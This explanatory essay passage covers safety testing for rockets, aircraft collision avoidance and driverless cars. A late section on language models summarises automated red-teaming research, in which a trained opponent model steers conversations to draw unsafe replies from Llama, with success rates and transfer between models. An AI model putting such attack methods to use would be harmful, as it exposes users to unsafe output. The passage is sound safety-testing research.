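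As the active unit stopped, it sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket veered sharply, began to break up and destroyed itself, as its designers intended in such a case.

The engineers had looked for this type of error. They identified seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and because they believed those values could never get large enough to cause an error. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory. The companies and agencies involved had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification.

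That decision also determined what the supplier tested. The supplier tested the unit in harsher physical conditions than the flight would bring, but never simulated Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. It could have done so on the ground by turning the unit on a table while feeding it artificial acceleration signals. According to the Inquiry Board, this test would have exposed the fault. The supplier didn't run it mainly because the specification gave no trajectory to test against.

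The simulations of the whole flight gave the project another chance to find the fault. The project originally planned to include the real units, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, because the engineers considered the units fully tested already and the test electronics could not reproduce their precision. The engineers also needed a model to simulate a breakdown, and the simulator worked in steps of six milliseconds while the real units worked in steps of one. The Inquiry Board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought the project should have given up some precision to test the real equipment together. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the trajectory from the flight, and the software failed in the same way.

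Ariane 5 is a poor example of combinatorial growth, although people often cite it to show how hard testing is. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo count it as a failure with a single condition, a higher horizontal speed than before, so one realistic test run would have been enough to reveal it. It fits Leveson's account better, since both inertial reference units were working when they shut down, and the backup didn't help because it had the same mistake.

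Running the missing test would have taken far less work than designing the rocket, but it was hard to know that the test was missing. An engineer can check a unit against its specification line by line, but to find what the specification leaves out, they have to study the rocket and its flight and question assumptions that several organisations have already approved. The Inquiry Board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

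### Do late fixes cost 100 times as much?

Software engineers often also justify heavy spending on early checks by saying that a fault becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in the system. In the best-known version, from Roger Pressman's software engineering textbook, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release. Something like this is plainly true of hardware, because a chip company that finds a mistake after manufacture may have to make the chip again, but the evidence for software is much weaker.

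Many articles attribute Pressman's numbers to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". In a note called *Rubric*, Laurent Bossavit, who has written a book on poorly supported claims in software engineering, traced them to course notes from 1981. The institute was an internal training programme for IBM staff, and nobody has produced the project data behind the numbers. Another chart on the cost of faults has a similar problem. *Diseased disciplines* quotes the chart's author admitting that an earlier study hadn't accurately recorded how long the repairs took, and had used averages from other studies.

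Better evidence exists, but it is old. In the 1970s, the engineer Barry Boehm collected figures from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and other companies, which showed the cost of fixing an error rising about a hundredfold even before delivery. The rise was much smaller for small projects. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly every later citation led back to Boehm's work, and that the original data were no longer available to check. One NASA paper listed nine studies in support of the claim, but only one used real project data, and several used made-up examples.

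Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their work by the minute. They compared the stage at which each fault entered the project with the stage at which developers removed it. A typical coding fault took 10 minutes to deal with in a code review, 13 in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing with users. A fault in the requirements took 13 minutes in an early review and 24 in system testing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for planning faults, which took 8 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in tests of single units of code. Even among the slowest tenth of repairs, the time rose by no more than about a factor of three.

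These results are strong evidence against a general law, but they don't directly test the famous 60-to-100 figure, which is for faults found after release. The logs stop before then. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older reports showed steep increases well before delivery, which should have been visible in their data. This reply is fair for Boehm's curve but weaker for Pressman's, where most of the increase comes after release. The projects were also small, typically six people working for about two months. All of them used the Team Software Process, which relies on frequent reviews and was developed by the institute where two of the researchers worked. About a quarter of the repairs were simple changes to documentation. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may still exist in very large or complex systems.

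In Computer Things' *I ****ing hate Science* (2021), Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods for checking software, dismisses the IBM chart but still leans towards a modest version of the claim. He cites a study in which the faults that took longest to fix, at six days or more, included unwanted interactions between features and poor performance of the whole system. Engineers can catch these more easily while planning than while coding. Wayne calls this conclusion tentative and had not checked all the papers behind it.

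Looking for every fault early doesn't necessarily save money, even if late fixes cost more. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* points out that the usual argument leaves out the cost of finding the faults. Some coding mistakes appear only when the parts run together, and people who won't read a requirements document may be happy to try a working program.

A flaw can also take little work to fix and still cause a major failure. After the Ariane 5 failure, the Inquiry Board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment routine immediately after lift-off. This is a small change at any stage, but the need for it was discovered in flight, when the rocket and its payload were lost.

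## How do engineers find failure scenarios?

Engineers start looking for failure scenarios before they have anything to test, using hazard analysis to work out on paper how the system could cause harm. Once they have code or a prototype, they can run it to look for failures.

### Working backwards from the accident

To build a fault tree, an engineer writes an unwanted event at the top and asks what could directly cause it. They repeat this for each cause until they reach events whose frequency they can estimate, such as the failure of a single part. If any one of several rare causes can produce the event, its probability is roughly the sum of theirs. If all the causes must occur together, their probabilities multiply, provided the causes are independent.

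Suppose an aircraft has two altitude sensors and a warning light that needs at least one of them. Each sensor fails once in 1,000 flights, and the light fails once in 100,000. The event at the top of the tree is the crew getting no warning, which happens if both sensors fail or the light fails. If the sensors fail independently, both fail on the same flight once in a million flights. Including light failures, the crew gets no warning on about 11 flights in a million, and the light causes 10 of those, so an engineer who trusted this tree would work on the light.

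But both sensors may fail from the same cause, such as ice that blocks them or a mechanic who sets them wrongly. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures come from something that disables the pair. These shared failures happen once in 10,000 flights, so a double failure is about a hundred times as likely as before. The crew now gets no warning on about 11 flights in 100,000, mostly because of the sensors. The second sensor cuts the risk of losing the altitude reading by a factor of ten, rather than the factor of a thousand predicted by the simple calculation.

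The shared fraction is hard to estimate because double failures are rare, so there are few records of them. It can also be much more than a tenth. Both of Ariane 5's inertial reference units ran the same software, so the fault that stopped one was almost certain to stop the other.

Nancy Leveson objects to fault trees because they begin with things breaking. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004), she argues that such methods work best for accidents in which physical parts fail, and can completely miss accidents in which none do. An engineer could have drawn a fault tree for the Mars Polar Lander with a branch for software that shuts off the engines too early, but they would have had to think of that branch themselves and would have had no failure rate to assign to it.

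### Looking for unsafe commands

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the commands that control the system. For example, Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) analyzes the "brake" command in an airliner's automatic braking system. A computer should give this command after landing or when the crew abandons a takeoff.

The analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as the aircraft leaving the runway. They then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, for example, that the aircraft must stay on the runway. Brake failure is only one possible cause of this hazard, so it doesn't belong on the list, and analysts who write it down at this stage may overlook other causes.

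Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The pilots can arm the brake computer or switch it off, and the computer commands the wheel brakes. Sensors report wheel speed, whether the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight, and the angle of the throttle lever. The computer uses these signals to keep a record of what the aircraft is doing, which Leveson calls its process model.

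The analysts then ask how the brake command could be unsafe. The handbook gives four ways.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The computer doesn't brake after landing, although the crew armed it |
| The command comes when it shouldn't | The computer brakes during a normal takeoff |
| The timing is wrong | The computer brakes too long after touchdown |
| The duration is wrong | The computer stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

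Each example includes a situation because braking is unsafe only in some situations. If a command were always unsafe, the engineers would have left it out of the system.

Finally, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. For example, the computer might brake during a normal takeoff because a faulty sensor reports that the pilot has pulled the throttle back, which the computer treats as a sign of an abandoned takeoff. The program would then be working as written. The analysts also look for cases where the computer gives the right command and the brakes don't carry it out. Unwanted braking early in the takeoff may leave the pilots time to notice and switch the computer off, but if it happens just after the speed at which they must commit to taking off, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway.

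In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) traces the loss of the Mars lander in the same way. The command "disable the thruster" is unsafe while the spacecraft is in the air. The computer gave it because the false touchdown signal had changed its process model to show the spacecraft on the ground. An analyst who asked what could make the computer give this command in the air might have identified the leg sensors as a possible cause without assuming that any part had failed. This chain is much easier to trace after the accident.

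Engineers can turn each scenario into a requirement or a test, such as sending the brake computer a false throttle reading during a simulated takeoff. The method doesn't give them the probability of each scenario. Harkleroad (2013), who reviewed the method for possible use at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found that it supports qualitative analysis and applies mainly to the early concept phase. The *STPA Handbook* also recommends it for finished designs.

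There is some evidence that STPA finds more failure scenarios than a fault tree does. The research organisation MITRE made a detailed fault tree of TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, for the FAA. Leveson later applied STPA to the same system and judged her analysis more complete. But she was judging her own method, and a longer list of scenarios doesn't necessarily prevent more collisions.

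### Bad inputs and broken parts

When there is code to run, engineers can fuzz it by running it on generated inputs, as SQLite's developers do. Purely random inputs rarely get past a program's early checks. If a program rejects any file whose first four bytes don't match a fixed code, random bytes will match about once in 4.3 billion tries. Many fuzzers therefore record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep any input that reaches a new part, and make small changes to it. If the program checks the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte reaches new code, and a fuzzer that changes one random byte at a time will find all four in about 4,000 tries. Fuzzing takes little effort and works well on code that reads files or messages from untrusted sources. Its weakness is the oracle problem, because without added checks it detects only crashes.

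In fault injection, engineers break something on purpose to see whether the rest of the system can handle it. They might disconnect a sensor, corrupt a value in memory or delay a message. The code that handles failures rarely runs in ordinary tests, so fault injection can expose mistakes that might otherwise stay hidden until a real failure. But engineers have to choose which faults to inject, and they tend to choose the ones the design already allows for. Switching off one of Ariane 5's inertial reference units, for example, would probably have shown the other one taking over, without revealing a fault that stops both.

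### A model of the sky

Developers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems test mostly in simulation, and the results are useful only if the simulated aircraft fly like real ones. Katz and colleagues describe how researchers build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they are close to each other.

The models behind ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Researchers picked out the encounters, extracted variables such as altitude and speed, and fitted a probability distribution to all the variables together. Fitting each variable separately would give unrealistic traffic. For example, aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, so separate fits would produce too many slow aircraft high up.

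An encounter model usually has two parts. One draws the starting positions and speeds of both aircraft, and the other draws what each does next, given what is happening now. The computer repeats the second draw to build a complete encounter. Researchers use one kind of model for aircraft under air traffic control, where a controller's instructions can affect both flight paths, and another for aircraft whose pilots fly independently by sight. For new types such as air taxis, there may be too few records to fit a model, so researchers have to rely on expert judgment.

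The computer then runs each encounter with and without the device and counts the near mid-air collisions. If there are 40 without the device and 5 with it, the risk ratio is 5/40, or 0.125.

The 5 don't have to be among the original 40, because a device can also cause a near collision between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. The risk ratio only shows the net effect. Lee and colleagues found an example in a prototype of ACAS X. Two aircraft were moving towards each other's altitude, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told both pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots could do so. ACAS X then strengthened its instructions in the same directions, which now brought the aircraft back together. In the matching simulation with TCAS, the pilots got no instruction and there was no near collision.

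Developers also have to keep pilots' trust, so they count needless alerts and changes of advice. In about 293,000 simulated encounters, ACAS X reversed its advice 556 times and TCAS 1,029 times. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 1,582 encounters with ACAS X and 3,196 with TCAS. The developers spent 15 months alternating between running simulations and adjusting the device to get the balance right.

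### Making rare failures common

The failures that matter most are so rare that ordinary simulation seldom produces them. Suppose a risky manoeuvre occurs in one encounter in 10,000, and one in 100 of those manoeuvres leads to a near collision. These near collisions then happen once in a million encounters. Engineers need about 100 of these to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%, so they would have to simulate about 100 million encounters.

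Importance sampling gets the same answer with far fewer runs. The engineers make the manoeuvre happen in half of all runs, so a near collision occurs about once every 200 runs. This makes the manoeuvre 5,000 times as common as in reality, so they give each near collision a weight of 1/5,000. Multiplying 1/200 by 1/5,000 gives one in a million, the correct rate. Observing a hundred near collisions now takes about 20,000 runs.

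This works because the engineers knew which manoeuvre was risky. Suppose near collisions also happen without it, in another one in a million encounters, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is then two in a million. But only 10,000 of the 20,000 runs leave out the manoeuvre, so the engineers have only about a 1% chance of seeing even one of these other near collisions. The other 99% of the time, they will report about half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If they do see one, it gets a weight of about 2 and raises their estimate to around 100 in a million, about 50 times the true rate.

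Katz and colleagues note that choosing which encounters to favour can be difficult. One technique is the cross-entropy method, in which engineers start with a guess, run the simulation, make encounters like those that came closest to failure more likely, and repeat. Engineers can also construct difficult encounters by hand, with extreme climb rates or accelerations, but they are unlikely to think of every kind.

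### Letting a program look for the failure

Adaptive stress testing revealed the weaknesses in ACAS X. Lee and colleagues set up the search as a game with a state, actions and a reward, in which an opponent plays against the device by controlling the parts of the encounter that would otherwise be random.

The state is the situation in the simulator at a given second, including the movements of the aircraft and the advice so far. The action is what the opponent makes happen in the next second, such as a pilot starting to climb or tightening a turn. The reward depends on what happens:

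- If the encounter ends in a near collision, the opponent gets a fixed bonus.
- If it ends without one, the opponent gets −d, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.
- At every step before the end, it gets log p(x | s), the logarithm of how likely the action x is in the state s.

The reward uses logarithms because rewards add up, while the probabilities of successive events multiply. Two events with probabilities of 1/10 and 1/100 have a combined probability of 1/1,000. Their logarithms to base 10 are −1 and −2, which add up to −3, the logarithm of 1/1,000. An opponent that maximises the sum of the logarithms therefore finds the most likely sequence of events. The bonus is large enough that causing a near collision takes priority over making it likely. The distance d guides the search before it has found any failure, because a run in which the aircraft pass 600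 feet apart scores better than one in which they pass two miles apart.

To choose its actions, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search. It keeps a tree of the sequences it has tried, and at each point in the tree it usually follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n)

Here Q is the average reward from runs that took the branch, N is how often the search has reached this point, n is how often it has taken this branch, and c is a constant the engineers choose. The second term is a bonus for branches the program has rarely tried. Suppose the program has reached a point 104 times, taking one branch 100 times and another 4 times. With c at 100, the value Lee and colleagues used, the bonus is about 22 for the first branch and 108 for the second. The program will try the second again unless its average reward is at least 86 lower than the first's. From time to time the program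 adds a new branch, plays out the rest of the encounter at random and uses the result to update Q along the path. For each two-aircraft encounter, it did this 2,000 times and returned the best sequence it had found.

The FAA had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so the researchers couldn't see its internal state or reset it to an earlier point. They solved this by controlling the simulator's random number generator. Each action is a seed, a number that determines all the random events in one second of the simulation. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the encounter from the start. Engineers can replay a failure in the same way, and they can use the method on any system that runs in a simulator whose random number generator they can control, even if they can't look inside the system.

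The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. These rates aren't comparable, because the two-aircraft encounters came from the radar-based model, while the three-aircraft encounters began with all three heading for the same point. In one encounter, an aircraft had another below it and a third descending from above, and Lee and colleagues weren't sure that any advice could have resolved this. In other near collisions, a pilot flew opposite to the device's advice in the seconds before obeying it.

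The researchers searched for cases where TCAS failed and ACAS X didn't, and found one in which two aircraft crossed in altitude three times. The aircraft were flying almost head-on at the same height, and TCAS gave its first advice just as they crossed, so following it brought them closer together. TCAS then reversed the advice, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots could respond. When the pilots followed the reversed advice, the aircraft crossed a third time and nearly collided. ACAS X advised the pilots slightly earlier and didn't reverse its advice. Finding this case showed engineers a specific problem to fix, the cycle of late advice and delayed response.

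Lee and colleagues also compared the search with plain random simulation, giving each the same computing time on the same laptop. The search found more near collisions the longer it ran, and random simulation found none. They didn't compare the search with importance sampling, which would have been a harder test.

The likelihoods from the search also cover only what happens after the encounter begins, not how likely the aircraft were to be in their starting positions. For one of the ACAS X failures, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether aircraft would ever get into its starting positions.

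### Proofs and flight tests

None of these simulations can rule out a failure, but formal methods sometimes can. A model checker, for example, checks whether a property holds in every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach, and a theorem prover derives the property by logic. If either succeeds, the property holds in every case the model covers, including cases nobody has simulated.

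The guarantee depends on the model's assumptions. If a proof assumes that the other aircraft never accelerates beyond some limit, it doesn't apply to one that does. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers often have to simplify the system or check only part of it, because the number of states grows too fast. When a theorem prover fails to find a proof, engineers may not know whether the property is false or the proof is just too hard to find.

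Researchers have also verified small neural networks trained to reproduce the large ACAS X table in less memory. Katz and colleagues explain that engineers can check, for example, that the network always advises a pilot to climb if both aircraft are flying level and the pilot's is higher. A proof of this covers every combination of speeds and distances in the chosen range. But it covers only a single piece of advice, and many of the failures that Lee and colleagues found came from a series of instructions and delayed responses.

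Flight tests check the assumptions behind the simulations. After the scripted flights, airline pilots flew with ACAS X for nine months across the United States on unscripted flights. The results led engineers to change its early warnings about nearby traffic and how it tracked other aircraft. A similar trial of TCAS in the 1980s had revealed problems detecting other aircraft. Near collisions are so rare that nine months is far too short to measure how often they happen, but engineers can learn from these flights where real traffic and pilots differ from the simulated ones.

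### The same search on language models

Researchers have used adaptive stress testing on cars, language models and, as *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) notes, ships. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept the form of the reward but used a second language model as the opponent. The opponent adds lines to a harmless conversation from Reddit and tries to get the tested model to continue with something unsafe. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, judges the result. The opponent also gets a higher reward for lines that the tested model would likely have written itself.

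The test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Over three turns of conversation with the trained opponent, Llama Guard judged 39% of the model's replies to be unsafe. The figure was 7.4% for the best rival method and 2.6% when an untrained copy of the model played the opponent. The trained opponent's lines were also more predictable than prompts people had written to provoke chatbots, so a filter for strange text would be less likely to catch them. An opponent trained against one model often worked on others. In a separate comparison, one trained against Mistral 7B got unsafe replies from Llama about 70% of the time, compared with about 23% for one trained against Llama itself.

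The failures were also useful for training. Hardy and colleagues trained GPT-2, an old and much smaller model, to avoid the opponent's kind of text. In one test, the average unsafety score of its replies fell from 0.160 to 0.076.

These results show that the method works on language models, but they don't show how safe a finished chatbot is, because the models had not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. The method also estimates how likely an event is from the tested model's own predictions of text, whereas for ACAS X it used records of how people fly. Users may type very different things from what the model predicts.

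Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, tested language models that drive a simulated car. At each moment, the model reads a description of the traffic and chooses whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. The researchers took one moment at a time and searched through different versions of its description and the instructions. A version can remove some of the four types of sensor reading, add noise, shuffle the details, leave out worked examples, or ask for a cautious or an aggressive style. This combines fault injection with changes of wording. The search looked for and found versions that make the model give inconsistent answers and versions that make it choose actions that lead to a crash.

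Each moment has only 240 possible versions, because there are 15 combinations of sensors and four other choices with two options each. Testing every version with five answers each takes 1,200 answers, so for a single moment the search only saves money. It matters more when engineers want to test many moments, since the researchers estimate that even 20 could cost over $100. They used four small models. When they altered the description by hand, DeepSeek-R1 14B changed its decisions less often than Llama 3.2 3B.

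More recent work finds that searches that learn from earlier results outperform fixed or random tests on language models too. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), which covers five applications and eight models, a guided search found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing. When the researchers also rewarded the search for variety, it found fewer failures but more types of failure. A search rewarded only for the number of failures can therefore score well by finding the same problem repeatedly. *ProbeLLM* (2026) addresses this by grouping individual failures into recurring patterns, and reports a much broader range of failures than fixed benchmarks reveal.

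*CART* (2026) starts from existing test cases and adapts them to each model's replies. This revealed weaknesses that the original cases missed, more so for DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM than for Claude. The researchers warn that the share of the search's tests that target each type of risk does not estimate how common that risk is in real use. Estimating that would require a model similar to the encounter models for aircraft, but fitted to what users actually ask.

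### What the model leaves out

A search can only find failures that are possible in its model of the world. In the simulator that Lee and colleagues used, pilots always obeyed the device after a few seconds. Over Überlingen, the pilots of one aircraft followed the controller's instruction instead, so the search could never have found that scenario, however long it ran. The researchers could have added pilots who disobey, but to judge how likely such a scenario is, they would also have needed to know how often and in what circumstances pilots disobey.

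The other methods have the same weakness. A fault tree contains only the causes someone thought of. STPA depends on its diagram of commands and feedback, and the *STPA Handbook* notes that this diagram usually omits purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how a fire might spread. Importance sampling takes its encounters from the same model as ordinary simulation. In the language model tests, Hardy and colleagues could find only the kinds of harm that Llama Guard can detect, and Llama Guard classifies text without information about who will read it or why.

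Engineers have to keep comparing their models with the real world, even after the system is in use, to find out what the models are missing. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X tells a pilot to manoeuvre, it also broadcasts a report, which regulators and researchers collect. According to Katz and colleagues, the TCAS reports showed that its rules didn't suit the way controllers and pilots use busy airspace. The developers of ACAS X used this finding to greatly reduce unwanted alerts.

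In January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. It was the world's first mid-air collision involving a passenger jet in nine years. TCAS had worked as intended, so a search for cases where it broke its own rules would not have found this scenario. Katz and colleagues see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters, with a new version called ACAS Xr.

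## How much testing would show that a system is safe?

When a search for failures finds none, engineers can use the number of trials to judge how strong the evidence of safety is. The rarer failures must be, the more trials engineers need. For systems with the strictest safety requirements, the number is so large that nobody could finish the test.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p each time it runs, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails once in 100 runs will pass 10 trials in a row about 90% of the time, 100 trials about 37% of the time and 300 trials about 5% of the time. An engineer who has seen a system pass 300 trials in a row can therefore be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 100 runs, because a system that failed more often would rarely pass them all.

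For any other failure rate, the engineer sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 95% confidence, and replacing the 3 with 4.6 gives 99%. If the system fails once during the test, the engineer needs about 4.7/p trials in total to support the same claim at 95% confidence.

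"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the system is good enough, but that chance also depends on what the engineers knew about the system beforehand.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same throughout. A thousand test flights in the same calm weather are much weaker evidence of safety than a thousand in varied conditions. The third assumption no longer holds once a test finds a fault and engineers fix it. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), explain that the British nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one, so testing has to start again. To show with 99% confidence that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, engineers have to run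 it through 4,600 demands without a failure. If it fails on demand 4,599, they fix the fault and run all 4,600 again.

### Counting miles

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. The rule of three gives 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

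This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars are about as dangerous as human drivers, people will die during the test, and the researchers will have to estimate the death rate. To get within 20% of it with 95% confidence, they need to observe (1.96/0.2)² deaths, or about 96, which takes 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Safer cars would take even longer to test, because deaths would be rarer.

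Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testing for them would take only about 4 million miles if no one were injured. But even good cars will be in some crashes that injure people. If they injure people about as often as human drivers do, measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 125 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths or injuries before the cars go on sale.

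Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since covered most of that distance with paying passengers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. At the end of 2025, Waymo had put the reduction at 92%.

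The difference between 3 and 58 is far too big to be luck. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the true number for Waymo's cars is unlikely to be above about 9. Waymo's cars had roughly 180 crashes with any injury, 82% fewer than the 1,000-plus that human drivers would have had.

The reduction in crashes varies a lot by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, against an expected 93. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169. They also had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, but that difference is not statistically significant.

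It is still unclear how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on deaths. Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't give a death rate. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, the distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for. A small sample can also make cars look safer than they are. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the distance its cars had covered in Atlanta, and its cars had none. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about three times in ten.

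The comparison has other weaknesses. The miles span several years of software updates, so they come from a series of systems, and the nuclear industry's rule would restart the count with each one. The human figures leave out freeways. Waymo also did the analysis itself, although it used crash reports that other researchers can check. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 of the more serious reports, from August 2025 to March 2026, and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, which supports Waymo's claims.

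The same review describes a crash that a count like Waymo's can miss. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, because police records treat human drivers the same way. It therefore leaves out crashes that a Waymo causes between two other vehicles.

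Kalra and Paddock's argument was about evidence gathered before release. Waymo got its 271 million miles by running its service, so its record doesn't refute their argument.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard than cars do. The usual target for systems whose failure could destroy an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this target isn't excessive. With 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, a system that just meets it still has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

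By the rule of three, the system would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. A machine that only just met that target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 such machines running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could afford more than ten machines.

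They then looked at three ways to shorten the test. The first is to find and fix faults, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But each fault takes longer to find than the last, and at ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take around 340,000 years.

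The second is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem. Suppose the versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably not reveal this, and the engineers would still believe a failure rate more than 300 times too low. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

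The third is to test faster than real time, which works for a system that acts rarely. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes about 16 months. Faster testing doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second and take about as long to handle each one in a test as in flight.

### What engineers knew before the test

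Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. They treat probability as a degree of belief and ask what an engineer should believe after a clean test. If the engineer started with no relevant knowledge and the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000, and about a one in a thousand chance of lasting a million. It would have an even chance of lasting another billion hours only if it had already run for a billion without a failure.

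Before testing begins, engineers already know who wrote the program, how the team checked it and how similar programs have performed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that this knowledge makes an engineer 90% confident that a program has no dangerous faults, and that such a fault would make it fail once in 1,000 demands. After 3,000 demands without a failure, the chance that the program has the fault drops from 10% to about half a percent. But if the fault would cause a failure only once in a million demands, the same test leaves the chance almost unchanged at 10%. For very rare failures, nearly all the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

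Littlewood and Strigini doubt that engineers can usually justify that much confidence. If all eight programs produced by a development method have been excellent, and nothing else is known about the method, the formula they use gives a 90% chance that the ninth will be excellent too. This is encouraging, but the remaining 10% is far more than one in a billion. Proofs help more, but they depend on their assumptions and can contain errors.

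Aviation standards bodies had already accepted that they couldn't measure software failure rates this low. Their guidance sets no numerical target for software errors and asks developers to follow good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that these practices don't provide the missing assurance. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes two responses to their objection. Some engineers wanted to give up on probabilities for design faults and improve the practices. Others cited their argument in defence of the existing rules, arguing that it's unreasonable to demand a number nobody can produce.

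The second group's view has some support, because some critical systems have turned out to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini's 2000 paper mentions a tentative estimate that certain avionics software failed between once in 10 million and once in 100 million hours. But engineers only learned this after the software had been in use for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini reply to both groups that deciding which practices are good enough requires comparing how often the resulting systems fail, which is a question about probability.

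Littlewood and Strigini would now separate the claim that a program is perfect from the claim that it fails once in some number of hours. Reviews and proofs are better evidence for the first claim, because they aim to show that a program has no faults of a certain kind. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what tests can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although people often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can pay for.

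### Software small enough to count

For some programs, engineers can get a useful estimate of reliability in an afternoon. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests at Britain's defence laboratory on a control program already in service. An ordinary computer ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, including checking every answer against a formal specification. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure. At that rate, a machine with 32 cores could finish them in under eight minutes.

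If the program takes only three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags as input, it has 2²⁷ possible inputs, or about 134 million. The same machine could try them all in less than four hours. For software that shuts a system down in an emergency, trying every input that should trigger a shutdown may be enough, although a safety argument would also have to cover needless shutdowns.

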